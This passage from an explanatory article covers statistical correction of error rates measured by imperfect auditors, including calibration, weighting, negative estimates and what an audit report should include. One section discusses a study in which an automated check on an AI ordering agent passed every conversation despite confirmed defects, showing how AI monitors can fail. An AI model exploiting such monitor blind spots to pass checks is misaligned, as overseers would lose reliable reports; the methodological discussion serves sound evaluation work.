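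If the auditor makes more mistakes on heavily weighted cases, correcting the estimate with an unweighted average of its error rates will give the wrong result. Suppose a tenth of posts receive half of all views. The auditor wrongly flags 2.8% of the popular posts that break no rule and 0.8% of the others, which averages 1% over posts but 1.8% over views. If 2% of views go to posts that break the rules, and the auditor catches 80% of those posts, the measured rate is 3.4%. Correcting it with the 1% average gives 3.0%, which is 50% above the true rate of 2%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the posts for human validation with the same sampling scheme as the measurement.

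Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and monitors the auditor's error rates. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. By the first rule, both invented audits need correcting, since the false-alarm rate is 39% of the measured rate in the blind audit and 17% in the open one. When violations are very rare, the false-alarm rate must be very low to stay under this threshold. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the findings false.

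Leaving a small, stable bias in place is sensible for tracking trends, but sudden changes need more care. The company's team treats unexpected rises as suspect, relabels the same posts, and sends the positive labels that most influence the estimate to experts. This can show whether an alarm is genuine, but replacing the original labels with the experts' verdicts would introduce the problem of one-sided adjudication into the series. Dobi and colleagues describe a safer way to handle a bias the experts confirm, which is to re-estimate the model's error rates and correct the affected days with the formula.

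### Negative estimates and auditors that find nothing

The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate. If the blind auditor recorded only 7 findings in 1,000 decisions, the formula would give (0.7% − 1%) ÷ 79%, or about −0.4%. Edwards and colleagues note that a negative result can be a sign that the assumptions about the auditor are wrong or that the calibration data don't fit the audit.

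Negative estimates can also happen by chance when the system makes very few errors. With a true error rate of 0.2% and correctly known auditor error rates, more than a quarter of audits of 1,000 decisions would give a negative estimate. An organisation can report such an estimate as zero, with an upper limit. But it should keep the negative figures when averaging several audits, because replacing them with zeros would make the average too high.

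An audit result is harder to interpret when the auditor records no findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the false-alarm rate.

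The failure came mainly from the design of the check, not from the language model that reviewed the conversations. The developers had built the check to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule, so the model's notes had no effect on the result. The model flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, yet the check passed every one.

If an auditor is known to catch 80% of errors, finding none in 1,000 decisions is good evidence that the true error rate is below about 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that finds no errors cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This is right for their system, because its detection rate may have been zero. Seeding cases with known errors can distinguish the two situations, provided the seeded cases pass through the entire process up to the published verdict.

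The study also shows how easily the inputs can be mismatched. It calculates that if a check like its own reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. But its detection rate of about 20% is the share of recurring problems that the check ever caught, not the share of defective conversations it flagged, and its false-alarm rate is an assumption. The study rightly presents the range as an illustration. A usable correction needs the reported rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to be counted in the same unit.

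### Errors in the calibration labels

When the expert who labels the calibration cases makes mistakes, the correction replaces the auditor's bias with the expert's. An expert who catches every error but wrongly rejects 1% of correct decisions makes the blind auditor's detection rate look like 54%, as in the earlier example. Correcting with that figure gives (2.58% − 1%) ÷ (54% − 1%), or 3.0%, which is the error rate the expert would have measured by reviewing every decision.

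Prediction-powered inference and double sampling share this weakness because they treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Choi and colleagues suggest applying the correction again, using the expert's own error rates. In this example, the corrected rate is (3.0% − 1%) ÷ (100% − 1%) = 2.0%. But measuring the expert's error rates requires a more reliable standard than the expert, and each correction adds uncertainty. If the expert's accuracy is unknown, one label per case is generally not enough to determine the true error rate.

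The calculation also assumes that the auditor and the expert make mistakes independently. If they share a misreading, the correction will miss the resulting errors. Calibrating one AI auditor against another is therefore risky, since the AI peer reviewers studied by Kim and colleagues often raised the same criticisms.

### Which decisions were wrong

The correction changes the estimated number of errors but doesn't change any label. In the blind audit, it lowers the estimate from 26 errors to 20. The organisation still has 26 findings, about 10 of which are false alarms, and about four errors remain among the 974 cleared decisions. The organisation can't tell which findings are false alarms or which cleared decisions are errors. Removing six findings to match the corrected total would be arbitrary and would probably discard some real errors.

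The organisation can calculate the chance that a given type of label is right. The share of findings that are real errors is the detection rate times the true error rate, divided by the measured error rate. For the blind audit, this share is 62%.

Two audits with the same corrected rate can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Both invented audits have a corrected rate of 2%, but the blind audit identifies six more of the wrong decisions. Double sampling also helps to find individual errors, because it corrects the labels of the decisions that the expert re-reviews.

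### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the calculation and judge its assumptions. An audit report should include:

- the number of decisions audited, the number of findings and the uncorrected rate
- whether the auditor saw the system's decision, and whether the audit asked for a fresh decision or a judgment of defensibility
- the number of wrong and correct calibration cases, how many of each the auditor flagged, where the cases came from and who determined the right answers
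- which decisions received a second review, how the organisation chose them, and how many verdicts changed in each direction
- the corrected rate and the method, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the calibration

For the invented blind audit, the write-up could be short: "Auditors who could not see the system's decisions made their own decisions on 1,000 random cases and disagreed with the system on 26 (2.6%). In the same months, they caught 40 of 50 planted errors and wrongly flagged 5 of 500 planted correct decisions. Experts had established the answers to the planted cases. Correcting for the auditors' error rates gives an estimated system error rate of 2.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.7%. Nobody re-reviewed the auditors' labels."

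The report should include the uncorrected rate even when the correction is sound, so that readers can redo the correction if a later study produces better estimates of the auditor's accuracy. An organisation that changes its auditor, instructions or calibration sample should calculate the error rate for at least one period using both the old and the new arrangement, so that readers don't mistake the effect of the change for an improvement in the system.

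An organisation without a calibration sample can still show how much the estimated error rate depends on the auditor's accuracy. Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible auditor error rates and excluding any that could not have produced the measured figure. If the organisation thinks its auditor catches between 60% and 90% of errors and wrongly flags between 0.5% and 2% of correct decisions, a measured rate of 2.6% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 3.5%, before allowing for sampling error.
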